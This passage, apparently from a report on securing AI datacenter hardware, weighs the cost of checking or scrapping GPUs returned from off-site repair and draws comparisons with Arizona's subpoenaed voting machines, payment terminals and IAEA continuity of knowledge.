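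The total is about $2.35 million a year with standard checks on every module and the price of the quarantined modules spread over five years. The next table changes one assumption at a time to show which matters most.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a year | 9,125 | 360, the A100 rate on the Delta supercomputer | $0.09 million |
| Length of quarantine | 3 days | 7 days | $3.1 million |
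| Labor cost per hour | $100 | $150 | $3.3 million |
| Hours per check | 2 | 4 | $4.2 million |
| What the vendor exchanges | One module | A baseboard with eight GPUs | $6.0 million |

The number of exchanges affects the cost most, changing it by a factor of 25, while the others each change it by less than a factor of three. An operator can also count exchanges from its own repair records within a few months. An operator that hasn't counted them could start with standard checks for everything, since even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the price of 100,000 GPUs, which is about $3.5 billion at $35,000 each.

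### When to stop repairing a machine

Some machines return from repair with the original fault. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a simulator for this problem, developed at the University of British Columbia and Meta. It divides servers into good ones, which fail only at random, and bad ones, which also have a lasting fault. A failed server usually gets automated repair, which takes about two hours, and harder cases go to a technician for about two days. Either repair can be reported as successful even though the fault remains.

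In the example settings, 15 percent of servers are bad, and their lasting faults cause failures at five times the random rate. Bad servers therefore fail six times as often as good ones in total, and their share of all failures at the start is

(0.15 × 6) ÷ (0.15 × 6 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51

In a hypothetical example that doesn't describe Meta's own machines, automated repair misses the fault in 40 percent of bad servers and manual repair misses it in 20 percent. About 20 percent of servers returning from automated repair are still bad, compared with about 10 percent from manual repair. If a server fails again after automated repair, the chance that it was never fixed is about 60 percent. Real clusters also have servers that fail repeatedly, such as the seven Meta servers that accounted for 37 interruptions.

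Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a simple remedy of scoring each server on its recent failures and retiring those that pass a limit. In their case study, a simulated job on 4,096 servers, retiring these machines was unnecessary because there were enough spares and repairs were quick, though they caution that other clusters may differ. The simulator also treats each repair as independent, so a third attempt is as likely to work as the first, but in a real cluster a fault that two workshops have missed is probably hard to find.

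The stronger reason for a limit is security. Each trip to a depot is another custody break, so three trips carry roughly three times the risk of one. If an attacker altered a part to fail intermittently, it would also keep returning to the same workshop, giving them repeated access. Repeated failures nearly always have innocent causes, but an operator defending against state attackers can't ignore this possibility.

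A workable rule is to allow a unit two off-site repairs in a year and retire it when a failure would require a third. Resets and repairs by the operator's own staff don't count, because the unit stays in the operator's custody. Before retiring a unit, staff should try it in another slot or server. The simulator allows for faults being attributed to the wrong server, and if the fault doesn't follow the unit when it moves, the cause lies elsewhere.

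### Arizona's voting machines

Election officials have applied a much stricter rule than the one in the table. In 2021 Arizona's state Senate subpoenaed voting equipment from Maricopa County and handed it to a contractor, Cyber Ninjas, to review the 2020 election. In her letter *Subpoenaed Election Equipment* (2021), Arizona's secretary of state, Katie Hobbs, urged the county never to use those machines again.

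Hobbs had consulted election security experts, including some at the federal agency CISA, and reported that they were unanimous. An accredited laboratory could examine the machines at great expense but couldn't guarantee that it would find every problem, so officials generally don't return machines to service even after an examination. The letter did not rule out using other machines of the same type, because the objection was to the loss of custody, not the design.

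In its reply, Maricopa County (2021) agreed not to use the machines in any future election and said it was working with its vendor to replace them. It had already acquired backup equipment for two local elections that spring.

These machines would fall in the bottom row of the decision table because they had wide reach and spent a long time outside the county's custody, with people who knew who owned them. Under the table, the county would scrap them if it had to resist an SL5 attacker, but reuse them after standard checks if it only had to resist criminals. Hobbs recommended replacing them without distinguishing between types of attacker, partly because Cyber Ninjas hadn't fully disclosed what it did with the machines and no official was allowed to stay with them throughout. This supports the rule that missing records should count against a part.

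The comparison fails on cost. The Senate had agreed to pay, without a limit, for any equipment compromised in its custody, according to Fronteras Desk's *Hobbs Says Subpoenaed Maricopa County Voting Equipment No Longer Usable*. An AI operator has to pay for replacements itself. Scrapping 9,125 modules a year would cost about $319 million, about 175 times the labor cost of standard checks, and every replacement would also arrive by carrier. Elections also depend on public confidence, so a machine that voters distrust is a problem even if nobody has tampered with it.

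### Payment terminals and nuclear material

The payment card industry's PIN security requirements, which cover terminals and other equipment that handle customers' PINs, allow devices to return to service after repair. The owner must destroy the secret keys in a device before it goes for repair, and may put it back into service only with assurance that nobody has modified or swapped it. The industry therefore treats a returning terminal much like a new one that has not yet been given its keys.

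AI operators can copy the principle used for payment terminals by giving a returned server its passwords and certificates only after it has passed every check. But payment terminals also have sensors that erase their keys if someone opens the case, so a terminal that still works has already passed a tamper test that most servers lack. A GPU's factory identity key is also permanent, so its owner can't erase it before a repair and load a new one afterward.

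Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency face the same problem when a seal breaks or a camera stops. They lose what they call *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or changed an item. They can often restore it for stored nuclear material by measuring the material again, since its quantity and enrichment are physical properties that are hard to fake. But after Iran removed the agency's cameras in June 2022, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and couldn't restore it.

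Staff can measure a returned GPU's identity and firmware again, as inspectors do with uranium, but no measurement shows whether someone copied its keys while it was away. Checking for an implant is also harder than checking uranium, because an inspector knows which quantities to measure, while a technician doesn't know what form an implant would take.
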